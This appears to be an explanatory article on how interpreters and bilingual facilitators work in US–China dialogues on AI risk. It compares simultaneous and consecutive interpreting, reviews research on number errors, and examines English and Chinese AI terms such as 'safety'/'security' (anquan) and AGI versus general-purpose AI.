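# Interpreters and bilingual facilitators in US–China dialogues on AI

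## How do American and Chinese AI experts talk across two languages?

American and Chinese specialists have been discussing the risks of artificial intelligence in closed meetings since about 2018, and their governments opened official talks on the subject in 2024. Much of the discussion is technical. Participants argue about how to test a military AI system, what counts as a serious loss of control over a model, and what one country should tell the other when something goes wrong. The two sides have different native languages. Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English, but these discussions depend on fine distinctions that even a fluent second-language speaker can miss. Someone therefore has to decide how to handle translation, and the meetings need people who can convey what is said in the other language.

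### Interpreters, facilitators and conveners

An interpreter renders speech from one language into another on the spot, while a translator works on written text. The interpreter's version of what a speaker said is the rendering. Interpreters work in three modes:

- In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter speaks while the speaker is still talking, usually from a booth into the listeners' headsets.
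- In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses from time to time and the interpreter then renders the passage, usually from notes.
- In whispered interpreting, the interpreter also keeps pace with the speaker but has no booth, and talks quietly to one or two listeners.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines facilitators as people who help participants have more productive conversations, for example by chairing. When two participants talk past each other, perhaps because of cultural differences, the facilitator can point it out. An interpreter who has rendered both speakers correctly may notice the same problem, but the interpreter's task is to render what each of them said. A bilingual facilitator can guide the discussion in both English and Chinese, switching as needed. The convener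 is the organisation that invites the participants and runs the meeting, and many US–China dialogues have one on each side.

Diplomats sort such meetings by who attends. Track I talks are official. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside outside experts. Track II talks bring together people from outside government, who may have close contacts inside it but speak only for themselves. R. David Edelman, a former US official who now takes part in a Track II dialogue, said in the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026) that such talks are attractive because experts can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability". Edelman added that serving officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies of every element.

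The tracks are less distinct than their labels suggest. Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts. These connections may limit what the Chinese participants can say and affect how others take their words. An American listening to a Chinese professor through an interpreter therefore has to work out both what the professor meant and whether the professor was repeating an official position.

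### The main dialogues

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, described its progress as "very jagged", with some rounds where nothing seemed to move, followed by sudden steps forward.

Another Track II series, on military AI, met in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* drew on interviews with two American participants, including Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The group had started by writing mutual definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It then moved on to standards for testing AI systems, and planned to take up generative AI and chemical and biological weapons.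 The participants worked through role-plays, such as one in which a fault in the algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. They soon saw that neither government would believe the other's claim that the killing was an accident.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from several countries, who sign a joint statement. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), there have been five: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. The Safe AI Forum and an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford hosted the three-day London meeting, where participants drafted and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks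 and biological misuse. At such meetings, the language question applies to the statement as well as the discussion, because signatories have to agree on exact wording.

The official talks have been less regular. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and envoys met in Geneva in May 2024, at about the same time as the Track II group met in Thailand. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the outcome. Later that year the two countries agreed on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons, which the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits to the Geneva meeting. They held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years after Geneva.

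Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026 ended the freeze, and the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, where officials discussed AI and trade (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry described this as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

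The two sides then announced that agreement in different words. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" in its English bulletin *Urgent* (2026) and did not mention the new name. Both texts are in English, so an interpreter cannot have caused the difference.

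The next round was due in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described the plans in an article carried by Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would first have to agree on what makes a risk "major" (重大风险) and which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control, because later coordination could not begin without shared definitions. They would then turn to rules for reporting incidents, such as which ones to report, how quickly, and with what information.

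Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said a dialogue there on "superintelligence" would let the two countries share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. It is unclear whether officials also held their own round of talks. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next dialogue, without mentioning that it had taken place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

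### What organisers have been told to do about language

The most specific published advice is a page in the 2023 report by Guest and colleagues. They had in mind a Track II meeting on catastrophic risks from AI, with mostly technical participants from at least the United States and China. They say that AI experts, including those in China, often know English well. This is plausible, but their evidence is fairly thin: one account of organising a cross-cultural workshop, the use of English at the big AI conferences, and the general spread of the language. Language can still be a problem because the topics are extremely technical and some AI safety terms carry different nuances in English and Chinese, so people can talk past each other without noticing. Guest and colleagues also cite a case in which subtly wrong translations of key terms in Chinese documents seem to have contributed to American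 misunderstandings of Chinese AI policy.

Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers can give some weight to fluent English when choosing whom to invite, though this leaves out some otherwise promising people. Organisers can also bring in interpreters (the report calls them "translators"), but participants may then have to wait for each rendering, and the length of the wait depends on the mode of interpreting. Guest and colleagues add that language skill alone is not enough and that organisers should look for people who also know the subject, for example machine learning.

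The third remedy is a glossary that explains the nuances of technical terms in both languages, written by the participants or by a separate group of experts. Guest and colleagues expect the work of writing one to be useful in itself as cooperation, and they cite a shared US–China glossary on nuclear security that seems to have helped in that way. They name no drawbacks, but a glossary takes experts' time to write and can only cover terms that somebody thought of beforehand.

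An organiser could use all of these remedies at once. Fluent English speeds up the conversation but does little to help when the two sides understand a term differently, so a glossary is still useful. Interpreters allow the organiser to invite people who don't speak enough English to take part in an English-only meeting.

Other recommendations in the same report would require more interpreting, although Guest and colleagues do not make the connection. They recommend shared meals and excursions, because trust grows in informal conversation, and small working groups when the main group is stuck. An interpreter in a booth cannot help at a meal, and several groups meeting at once need several interpreters. They also suggest that the facilitator restate a participant's view before anyone responds, to check that everyone has understood it. This might catch a mistranslation before it does damage.

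Guest and colleagues based this advice on handbooks for Track II diplomacy, their own knowledge of AI governance, and past meetings such as the Pugwash conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together to discuss nuclear arms. They write that they had limited experience with AI safety dialogues, and they did not test any of the remedies, so the page is best read as sensible planning advice. It still has some practical standing because one of the three, Fynn Heide, now heads the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

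Those who made suggestions in 2026 treated language more as an agenda item, and none of them mentioned interpreters. In May, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and Edelman's Chinese counterpart in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, included "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" among the narrow topics on which the two countries could usefully work. In July, Hass, with Geneva in mind, urged both governments to align their agendas and expectations before they meet. Yuyuan Tantian similarly insisted on defining "major risk" first.

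### What is public about the language arrangements

Very little is public about how American and Chinese AI experts talk across two languages. Tsinghua University's account of the London meeting gives the hosts, the length, the founders and the content of the statement, but not the working language or whether anyone interpreted. Hass and Edelman talked about seven years of meetings with Tsinghua without mentioning how the two sides understood each other. The official talks are no more open. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

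Confidentiality only partly explains why conveners say so little publicly about interpreting. Many closed meetings follow the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule doesn't stop a convener from announcing that it hired two interpreters and rented a booth. Most conveners probably just regard interpreting as logistics. If so, the details are more likely to turn up in agendas, job postings, and photographs that show booths or headsets than in public statements.

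Participants' own accounts are the most direct evidence that remains, but they are few and selective, and people usually give them for some other purpose. Shanahan recalled that the two sides talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until they put their definitions in print, and that where an American might say "system", the Chinese term might come out as "platform". The other American whom DefenseScoop interviewed, a former senior official, remembered a discussion of acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official proposed "a 75% safety level". When the Americans protested, he asked whether the cost was one dead American. The former official still could not tell whether this had been a joke. The story does not include what language the Chinese official was speaking or whether he spoke through an interpreter, so it cannot show whether a joke was lost in translation.

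Readouts, the summaries that conveners or governments publish after a meeting, show the words each side settled on. They are weak evidence about interpreting, because governments also choose their words for political reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* points out that after the May 2026 summit, the White House fact sheet named rare earths as a concern and China's main diplomatic readout did not. Such a difference may have nothing to do with interpreting.

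Published glossaries record how experts define their terms when they have time to think, which differs considerably from how they use them in a live argument. Two decades of US–China nuclear dialogue are a closer parallel because they involve the same two languages, a technical subject and some of the same unofficial formats, although the vocabulary of AI is newer and still changing. Researchers have also studied interpreting itself in courts, at conferences and at press briefings, where they can often compare a recording or transcript of the speaker with the interpreter's version. Their findings about memory, speed and error should apply reasonably well to an AI dialogue, since they concern the interpreter's task. Findings about how listeners react are less certain to apply, because a jury or a press corps wants different things from a speaker than a small group of scientists who expect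 to meet again.

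## Should the interpreting be simultaneous or consecutive?

The choice between simultaneous and consecutive interpreting affects how much participants can say in a session and which kinds of mistake are likely. Interpreters have traditionally held that simultaneous is faster and consecutive is more accurate. Simultaneous is faster because the interpreter talks while the speaker does, but experiments comparing their accuracy have had conflicting results.

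### How the two modes work

Suppose an American researcher is explaining a safety test and half the room is listening in Chinese. A simultaneous interpreter needs to hear enough of a sentence to understand it before speaking, so the Chinese runs a few seconds behind the English. If the researcher speaks 150 words a minute, a three-second lag is seven or eight words. The interpreter has to remember those words while saying the Chinese for earlier ones and listening to the next.

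Simultaneous interpreting is tiring, so interpreters share a booth and take turns. *Quality in simultaneous interpreting with text* (Zhao and Pöchhacker, 2025) studied the Chinese booth at a UN committee on outer space. One interpreter there rested for 40 minutes while two colleagues alternated, then interpreted a seven-minute speech.

In consecutive interpreting, the researcher may talk for anything from one sentence to several minutes before pausing. Writing words out in full often takes five to ten times as long as saying them, according to Gile's *Consecutive vs. Simultaneous* (2001). Interpreters therefore note only key items, such as names, figures and the links between ideas, and rebuild the sentences from these notes and memory.

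In whispered interpreting, the interpreter must sit beside the listener and often can't hear the speaker well. Doherty, Martschuk and colleagues (2022), in *An Eye-Movement Analysis of Overt Visual Attention During Consecutive and Simultaneous Interpreting*, consider whispered interpreting a poor way to get an accurate rendering. They also note that professional interpreters commonly switch between simultaneous and consecutive, so a convener can choose a different mode for each part of a meeting.

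### Why good interpreters make mistakes

Daniel Gile, a conference interpreter and professor in Lyon, developed what he called effort models in the early 1980s. He wanted to explain mistakes that he could not put down to weak language skills, ignorance of the subject or a badly delivered speech. Gile (1999), in *Testing the Effort Models’ tightrope hypothesis in simultaneous interpreting*, divides the interpreter's work into listening and analysis (L), short-term memory (M), speech production (P) and the coordination of these three (C). Each takes up some of a limited mental capacity:

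Total capacity used = C(L) + C(M) + C(P) + C(C)

Here C(L) is the capacity that listening takes up at a given moment, and the other terms are defined in the same way. The plus signs are not strict arithmetic, since the tasks may share some resources. Gile assumes only that each extra task usually adds to the load. The interpreter copes as long as the total stays within the available capacity and each task gets as much as it needs. An interpreter can therefore fail even with enough total capacity, for example by devoting too much to finding an elegant phrase and too little to listening.

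Gile's "tightrope hypothesis" is that interpreters work close to the limit of their capacity most of the time, so even a small extra demand can cause mistakes. Dense technical speech makes many such demands. A speaker might say, "We trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 12,000 more examples, and the failure rate fell from 31% to 4%." (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) The interpreter can't guess these figures from context, and the sentence has no filler that would allow time to catch up. While the interpreter is still converting 405 billion into Chinese units, the speaker has already reached the failure rate. The interpreter may get the size of the model right but lose the 31%. Gile calls this a failure sequence. Handling one part of the speech leaves the interpreter too little capacity for the next, so the mistake can appear in an easy sentence that follows a hard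 one.

Differences in word order add to the interpreter's load. Chinese often puts details such as where something happened, or with whom, before the verb, while English puts them after it. An interpreter who reorders everything has to hold more in memory. Gile cites a 1996 thesis by Andrew Dawrant on interpreting from Chinese into English, which suggests that interpreters try to avoid the extra memory load by guessing what is coming or by keeping the original order.

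To test the tightrope hypothesis, Gile asked ten professionals, nine of them with at least 15 years of experience, to interpret the same answer from a Kodak press conference from English into French. The answer was 245 words long and lasted 100 seconds. It contained one specialised term, which he translated for them beforehand. The interpreters went wrong in different places, and many of the errors came from only a few people. If certain passages were simply hard, most of the interpreters should have stumbled over the same ones. When they interpreted the answer again straight away, they corrected many of their mistakes, but some made new ones in passages they had got right the first time.

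This is decent evidence that overload matters, although Gile inferred the overload from the errors and did not measure it. The model has no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how dense a talk can be before it overloads an interpreter. In *The Effort Models*, Gile (2026) describes the models as a "didactic construct", or teaching tool. In practice, an organiser of an AI dialogue who marks the difficult sentences in a talk beforehand will still miss some of those that go wrong.

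Consecutive interpreting has two phases. In the first, the interpreter listens, remembers and takes notes, and may be as close to the limit of their mental capacity as in a booth. In the second, the interpreter speaks from notes and memory and sets the pace. Gile (2001) infers from this that the two modes have different weak points. A simultaneous interpreter may start translating a sentence that the speaker then abandons, while a consecutive interpreter hears how it ends before translating it. But a consecutive interpreter may leave an aside or a minor qualifier out of the notes because it takes too long to write down, and may then forget it. This is a worry in discussions of AI risk, where a qualifier such as "in most of our tests" may be what the other side most needs to hear.

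### How much time consecutive interpreting takes

Let a session last T minutes, and let t be the minutes of original speech in it. If interpreters render a share p of that speech consecutively, and each rendering takes r times as long as the original, the renderings take prt minutes. The session is then full when t + prt = T, which gives

t = T / (1 + pr)

Doherty and colleagues put consecutive interpreting at about twice the time of a conversation in one language, which corresponds to r = 1. For a 90-minute session with 12 speakers, the results are:

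| Arrangement | Original speech | Time per speaker |
|---|---|---|
| All speech interpreted consecutively (p = 1) | 45 minutes | 3 minutes 45 seconds |
| Half of it interpreted consecutively (p = 0.5) | 60 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Simultaneous | about 90 minutes | about 7 minutes 30 seconds |

The middle row would fit a meeting where everyone understands English and half of the speech is in Chinese. If the interpreter condenses and takes three quarters as long as the speaker (r = 0.75), the 45 minutes in the top row rises to 51. If the interpreter takes a quarter longer than the speaker (r = 1.25), it falls to 40.

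The share p matters more than the interpreter's speed, and it depends on whom the convener invites. If only two of the 12 participants speak in Chinese and everyone takes equal time, p is one sixth and 77 minutes remain for discussion. Those two may still need someone to whisper a translation of the English discussion to them. If everything were interpreted consecutively, giving all 12 people seven and a half minutes each would take three hours.

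The formula leaves out how quickly participants can reply to each other. After a two-minute objection, someone who depends on the interpreter can reply almost at once with simultaneous interpreting, but must wait another two minutes with consecutive. A 90-minute session has room for about 45 two-minute contributions with simultaneous interpreting, or 22 with consecutive.

### Which mode is more accurate?

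In a 2001 experiment, Gile reused the Kodak answer. He took the first-round recordings of the ten professionals who had interpreted it simultaneously and had ten others interpret it consecutively, in one stretch of 100 seconds. He then divided the speech into 28 segments and scored each interpreter's rendering of each segment, giving one point if it was faithful, minus one if it was erroneous, and zero if he couldn't decide. By his scoring, the simultaneous group did better on 21 segments and the consecutive group on six. Two other interpreters marked the transcripts without being told the mode, and the simultaneous group also led in their scoring, by 17 segments to nine and 17 to eight. The lead grew when Gile counted only differences of at least five points.

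The details partly fit the effort model. One sentence in the speech was incomplete, and all ten simultaneous interpreters had trouble with it while none of the consecutive interpreters did. The consecutive group more often dropped a digression and two minor modifiers. Gile urged caution about the overall result because he used a single short speech, and because the assessors read small segments in transcripts, where they may notice discrepancies that would pass unnoticed in a whole speech.

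Debra Russell, a sign language interpreter and researcher in Canada, got the opposite result. *A Comparison of Simultaneous and Consecutive Interpretation in the Courtroom* describes four mock trials in which four experienced interpreters worked in pairs between English and American Sign Language. The interpreting was 87% and 83% accurate in the two simultaneous trials, and 98% and 95% accurate in the two consecutive ones. During expert testimony, the part of a trial most like a technical presentation, the interpreters made errors in about 13% of utterances when working simultaneously and 5% when working consecutively.

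Most of those consecutive errors came from one trial in which the two interpreters failed to swap. They had planned turns of about 20 minutes, but one interpreted the expert for an hour and began making many mistakes after 30 minutes. Consecutive interpreters need relief too. This interpreter also tried to write everything down word for word, which did not help.

The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different kinds of consecutive interpreting. Gile's interpreters had to retain 100 seconds of speech, while Russell's waited only for a complete thought. *Consecutive and simultaneous interpreting* (Russell, 2005) likewise recommends consecutive for very short segments, without the long passages and notes that conference interpreters associate with the term. It is plausible that short segments give the interpreter time to understand each point with little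 risk of forgetting it, and that this advantage shrinks as the passages get longer. A proper test would vary the length of the passages while keeping the interpreters and speech the same. Sign language interpreting also differs from interpreting between spoken languages in that the interpreter hears only one of the two languages. Russell's study had only four interpreters, so some of the difference it found may be due to who worked on which trial.

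In a larger experiment, seventy interpreters each worked in both modes in a simulated police interview with a suspect who spoke Arabic, Mandarin or Spanish. Independent assessors rated the simultaneous performances higher in all three languages, including for keeping the speaker's style, keeping the small expressions that build rapport, and following interpreting protocol. This is encouraging for simultaneous interpreting, but it doesn't settle the question for dialogues on AI, because an interpreter can do well on all of these measures and still get a technical claim wrong.

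Zhao and Pöchhacker studied real simultaneous interpreting from English into Chinese. They compared one UN interpreter's versions of two similar speeches, one with the speaker's script in the booth and one without. The interpreter rendered 31% of the segments closely with the script, compared with 17% without it. Most of the other segments contained only small deviations, but some deviations were more serious. For example, the interpreter rendered "smaller, less expensive" satellites in Chinese as small satellites and cheaper planets.

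However, the interpreter left out important information 14 times with the script and only twice without it. Some of these omissions were remarks the speaker had improvised, but more were in the script. Zhao and Pöchhacker suspect that following a text closely makes an interpreter fall behind and then skip material to catch up. Both speakers read at about 150 words a minute, well above the 120 that the UN recommends. A slower speaker might have let the interpreter benefit from the script without the omissions, but this is a guess based on one interpreter and two speeches.

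### Numbers

Listeners can often work out a missed word from the rest of the sentence, but rarely a missed number. *Fluency in rendering numbers in simultaneous interpreting* (Kajzer-Wietrzny, Ivaska and Ferraresi, 2024) reports that professional and trainee interpreters in experiments got wrong or left out up to almost half of the numbers. A study of real European Parliament debates found an error rate of about 18% and attributed this lower rate to good teamwork in the booth. Numbers with four or more digits cause the most trouble. Kajzer-Wietrzny and colleagues also cite evidence that interpreters render numbers less accurately when the speaker talks fast or isn't a native speaker. A Chinese scientist who presents results in English may therefore make the numbers less accurate for colleagues listening to the Chinese interpretation.

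Between English and Chinese there is a further difficulty. English names large numbers in steps of a thousand: thousand, million, billion, trillion. Chinese has a unit for ten thousand, wan (万, 10⁴), and the next is yi (亿, 10⁸), or a hundred million. The interpreter has to regroup the digits as well as translate the words:

| English | Chinese units |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 150 wan |
| 70 billion | 700 yi |
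| 405 billion | 4,050 yi |
| 15 trillion | 15 wan yi |

AI researchers constantly use very large numbers for parameters, training data and costs. An interpreter who slips by one decimal place turns 4,050 yi (405 billion) into 405 yi (40.5 billion). A model with 40.5 billion parameters is plausible, so the listener would have no reason to doubt the figure.

Measures of computing power are even larger. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 100 yi yi yi, because three yi multiplied together make 10²⁴. Speakers of both languages can say "ten to the power of 26" instead, so the interpreter doesn't have to convert the number. The exponent still has to be right, because hearing 25 instead of 26 changes the amount tenfold.

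In *Decoding the Digits*, Zong, Song and Yang (2025) explain, much as Gile would, that converting large numbers is real-time arithmetic and draws on the same limited resources as the rest of the task. They had 18 trainee interpreters in China translate written Chinese aloud into English. The trainees worked harder and did worse when the large numbers appeared in Chinese characters than when they appeared as digits followed by wan or yi. Speakers can help by putting their figures on slides as digits. Software can also display spoken numbers to interpreters.

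The case study *Inaccuracies and strategies related to cognitive overload in simultaneous interpreting* (2026) followed a professional working between English and Mandarin at real events, where interviewees gave long, unprepared answers. Overload led to wrong numbers and to mistakes in the words next to them. The interpreter sometimes coped by saying a number almost as soon as it came up, and sometimes by deliberately leaving something out. These tactics are sensible, but the listeners cannot know that anything is missing.

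In theory, consecutive interpreting should help with large numbers. Gile argued that an interpreter working with Japanese, which has the same number units as Chinese, can write a number down as heard and convert it later, when there is less to do. He did not test this, and the Kodak speech had no large numbers. Numbers remain difficult in consecutive interpreting. Zong and colleagues cite a study of consecutive interpreting from English into Italian in which the error rate was a third higher for numbers than for other content, even among professionals.

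### Can the listeners catch mistakes?

A common argument for consecutive interpreting is that bilingual participants can correct the interpreter, because they hear the original and then the rendering rather than both at once. But Gile found such checks unreliable in a French-to-English classroom experiment (*Fidelity Assessment in Consecutive Interpretation*). Both the speaker and the students playing delegates missed some of the interpreter's errors and reported errors that the interpreter hadn't made. Experts might do better with terms from their own field, and two people who prepared a talk together will probably notice a wrong figure in it. Still, a convener shouldn't treat silence from the bilingual participants as proof that the rendering was right.

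Simultaneous interpreting has a reputation for hiding errors, and Russell's trials partly support this. Interpreters working from sign language sometimes produced fluent English with the wrong content. Lawyers and judges could not tell, and the interpreters did not always notice either. However, Russell saw this pattern in all four trials, so it can happen in consecutive mode too. When an interpreter corrected an answer in English, the second interpreter signed the correction so that the witness could confirm it, and this worked well. In a dialogue on AI, interpreters could similarly announce each correction in both languages.

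Consecutive interpreting also gives people time to think during the pauses, but only if they understood the original. A Chinese participant who follows English can use the two minutes of interpretation to prepare an answer, while a colleague who depends on the interpreter is still finding out what the speaker said. Chinese AI experts often know English, so if few of the Americans know Chinese, the Chinese side gets most of the extra thinking time and most of the opportunity to check the interpreter. A convener may be happy with that, but it is not neutral. None of the experiments measured whether the pauses lead to better answers.

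The evidence on which mode keeps a debate lively is mostly about what people prefer. All the lawyers in Russell's study preferred simultaneous interpreting because it seemed efficient, and they disliked consecutive in cross-examination because it changed the rhythm of their questions. The Deaf witnesses also preferred simultaneous, even though they found consecutive clearer. When Russell showed the lawyers and judges the error rates, they agreed that accuracy mattered most. People's preferences during a meeting are therefore a poor guide to how well they understand each other.

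In *The effect of interpreting modes on witness credibility assessments* (Hale, Martschuk and colleagues, 2017), 447 mock jurors followed a simulated trial in which the accused gave evidence in English, in Spanish with consecutive interpreting, or in Spanish with simultaneous interpreting. Overall, jurors remembered the facts about equally well in all three versions, but those who heard consecutive interpreting remembered less in the afternoon and found it more distracting. But they also judged the accused's evidence more favourably than the other jurors did and found the prosecution less convincing. The mode of interpreting made no difference to the verdict.

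The afternoon result is probably the most useful for a dialogue that lasts several days, because tired scientists may lose track of the discussion much as tired jurors do. The more favourable view of the accused is harder to apply to these dialogues, because scientists who already know each other are not deciding whether to believe a stranger and may pay less attention to how the evidence comes across.

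### Which mode for which part of a meeting

For a plenary discussion with a dozen or more people and both languages in regular use, simultaneous interpreting is the better choice. It certainly saves time, and the experiments don't show a consistent loss of accuracy. If the two sides are presenting official or carefully worded positions, a reasonable compromise is to interpret the opening positions consecutively and then switch to simultaneous for the debate. Russell concluded that interpreters could work simultaneously in cross-examination if they had first interpreted the witness's evidence consecutively, because by then they had heard the substance once. Nobody has tested this experimentally on a policy discussion, so the compromise rests on an analogy with the courtroom.

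Simultaneous interpreting also suits most technical presentations, provided that the interpreters get the text and slides in advance. In Russell's trials, almost all of the expert's testimony existed in written form, but the interpreters never asked for it. The UN comparison suggests that a script helps interpreters get the details right, but that a speaker who reads it fast can undo part of the benefit. At 120 words a minute, a ten-minute talk has room for 1,200 words, so a speaker who has written 1,500 should cut some. It also seems wise for the speaker to pause after the two or three figures on which the argument depends and let the interpreter repeat them from the slide. That advice is a judgement based on research into how interpreters handle numbers, and nobody seems to have tested it.

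The case for consecutive interpreting in short segments is strongest when participants are drafting a joint statement. The group discusses one sentence at a time, so the interpreter has little to remember, and everyone can compare the rendering with a text on the screen. These conditions are close to those in which Russell's interpreters were most accurate. Interpreting still takes up half of the time, but people arguing over a single verb may not mind the slower pace. An accurate rendering won't help if a word means different things to the two sides.

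Consecutive interpreting is more practical in a small group than in a plenary because fewer people share the speaking time. If four people meet for an hour and everything is interpreted consecutively, each has seven and a half minutes to speak, the same as each of 12 people in a 90-minute plenary with simultaneous interpreting. If only one participant needs help, whispering is quicker, but it may be less accurate and may distract whoever sits next to the interpreter. Which of the two is less disruptive is a practical judgement.

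At meals, the interpreter can either whisper or interpret consecutively, a sentence or two at a time, and there is only common sense to guide the choice. An interpreter can serve only one conversation at a time and can hardly eat while working. If conveners want people to get to know each other over dinner, it would help to seat those who share a language together, place the interpreter beside the guests who need one most, and give the interpreter a meal beforehand.

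## Which AI terms change meaning between English and Chinese?

An interpreter can hear every word of a sentence, have plenty of time to render it, and still leave the two sides with different ideas of what the speaker meant. With AI terms this happens in roughly four ways:

- One Chinese word covers two English ones. *Anquan* (安全) means both safety and security.
- One term has two accepted readings. *Tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI.
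- Both languages have the same pair of words, but people use them differently. This happened with "system" and "platform" in talks on autonomous weapons.
- A new label has no agreed counterpart. In September 2026 the US government began to call AI "super intelligence", and China kept its old term.

A good interpreter knows that *anquan* is ambiguous. But "system" seems straightforward in both languages, so only someone who knows the subject is likely to suspect a misunderstanding.

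### Safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security," which English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish. They use "safety" for preventing a model from doing harm, such as giving dangerous advice or escaping human control, and "security" for protecting something from an attacker, such as a thief who tries to copy the model. "Security" also makes people think of national security. A Chinese speaker can narrow *anquan* with another word, as in *guojia anquan* (国家安全, national security), but *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) could mean either AI safety or AI security.

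The English titles of Chinese documents go both ways:

| Chinese title | English title |
|---|---|
| 数据安全法 (2021) | Data Security Law |
| 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 (2024) | Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (translation by a Georgetown University research centre) |
| 人工智能安全治理框架 (2024) | AI Safety Governance Framework (official) |
| 网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求 (2025) | Cybersecurity technology: Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service (official) |

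The 2024 requirements and the 2025 standard have almost the same Chinese title. Someone who read only the English titles might conclude that China regulated safety first and security a year later.

The same thing happens within a single document. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is a glossary by Chinese experts at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and several other institutions. It draws on a paper about autonomous weapons that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. Where the glossary cites the Chinese version, acceptable weapons are ones that people can use "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably". Where it quotes the official English version, weapons should be "secure, reliable, manageable". The passages are different, but the Chinese very likely has *anquan* behind both "safely" and "secure", and *kekong* (可控, controllable)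 behind both "controllably" and "manageable". To an American officer, "manageable" implies much less control than "controllable".

The glossary's entry on trustworthy AI lists "ensuring social security" as a condition. Most Americans would take this to mean pensions, but the Chinese phrase is probably *shehui anquan* (社会安全), which means the safety of society.

For example, a Chinese participant might say 前沿模型发布前必须通过安全评估 (*qianyan moxing fabu qian bixu tongguo anquan pinggu*), which means that the most advanced models must pass an *anquan* assessment before release.

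If the interpreter says "safety assessment", the American may think of tests for dangerous abilities, agree, and offer to compare test methods. If the interpreter says "security assessment", the American may think of government inspectors examining how a company protects its models, and reply that American companies will never open their systems to a foreign security review.

The Chinese participant cannot easily spot the mistake, because "security review" also contains *anquan* when translated back into Chinese. The Chinese side hears an American refusing an *anquan* assessment and may well conclude that the United States opposes safety testing.

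Even "safety", translated as *anquan*, might not convey what the speaker means. China's *anquan* requirements for generative AI services also cover political content that the authorities prohibit. An American who agrees to "safety assessments" probably doesn't intend them to cover such content.

### General AI

*Tongyong rengong zhineng* is a natural Chinese rendering of both "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "general-purpose AI", because *tongyong* means "general" or "for general use". AGI usually means a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. General-purpose AI is a broader term for models that can do many different tasks, and it includes the chatbots people already use.

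In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. The first reading would mean that China's leaders had endorsed the pursuit of human-level machines, and the second that they wanted Chinese companies to build models like ChatGPT, released five months earlier. The Politburo also asked for an innovative environment and for attention to risks, which fits either reading.

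A month later, the city of Beijing used the same term in the title of a set of support measures. Many of them concern computing power, training data and large models, which suggests the broader meaning. But the city also encouraged research on brain-inspired AI and general agents as new routes to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which sounds more like AGI. The drafters may not have had a sharp distinction in mind. If so, an interpreter who picks one English term makes the policy sound more definite than it was.

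The ambiguity matters most when the two sides discuss obligations. For example, an American might propose that both countries report serious accidents with general-purpose AI, and the Chinese side might take this to mean AGI. The American would expect reporting to start at once, because general-purpose models are already widely used, while the Chinese side would expect it to start when AGI exists. The two countries could argue for years about whether it does.

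This misunderstanding is fairly easy to prevent. Chinese AI experts often use the English letters "AGI" when they speak Chinese. For the broader meaning, a speaker can say *tongyong mudi* (通用目的), literally "general purpose", or "models like the ones in use today".

### System and platform

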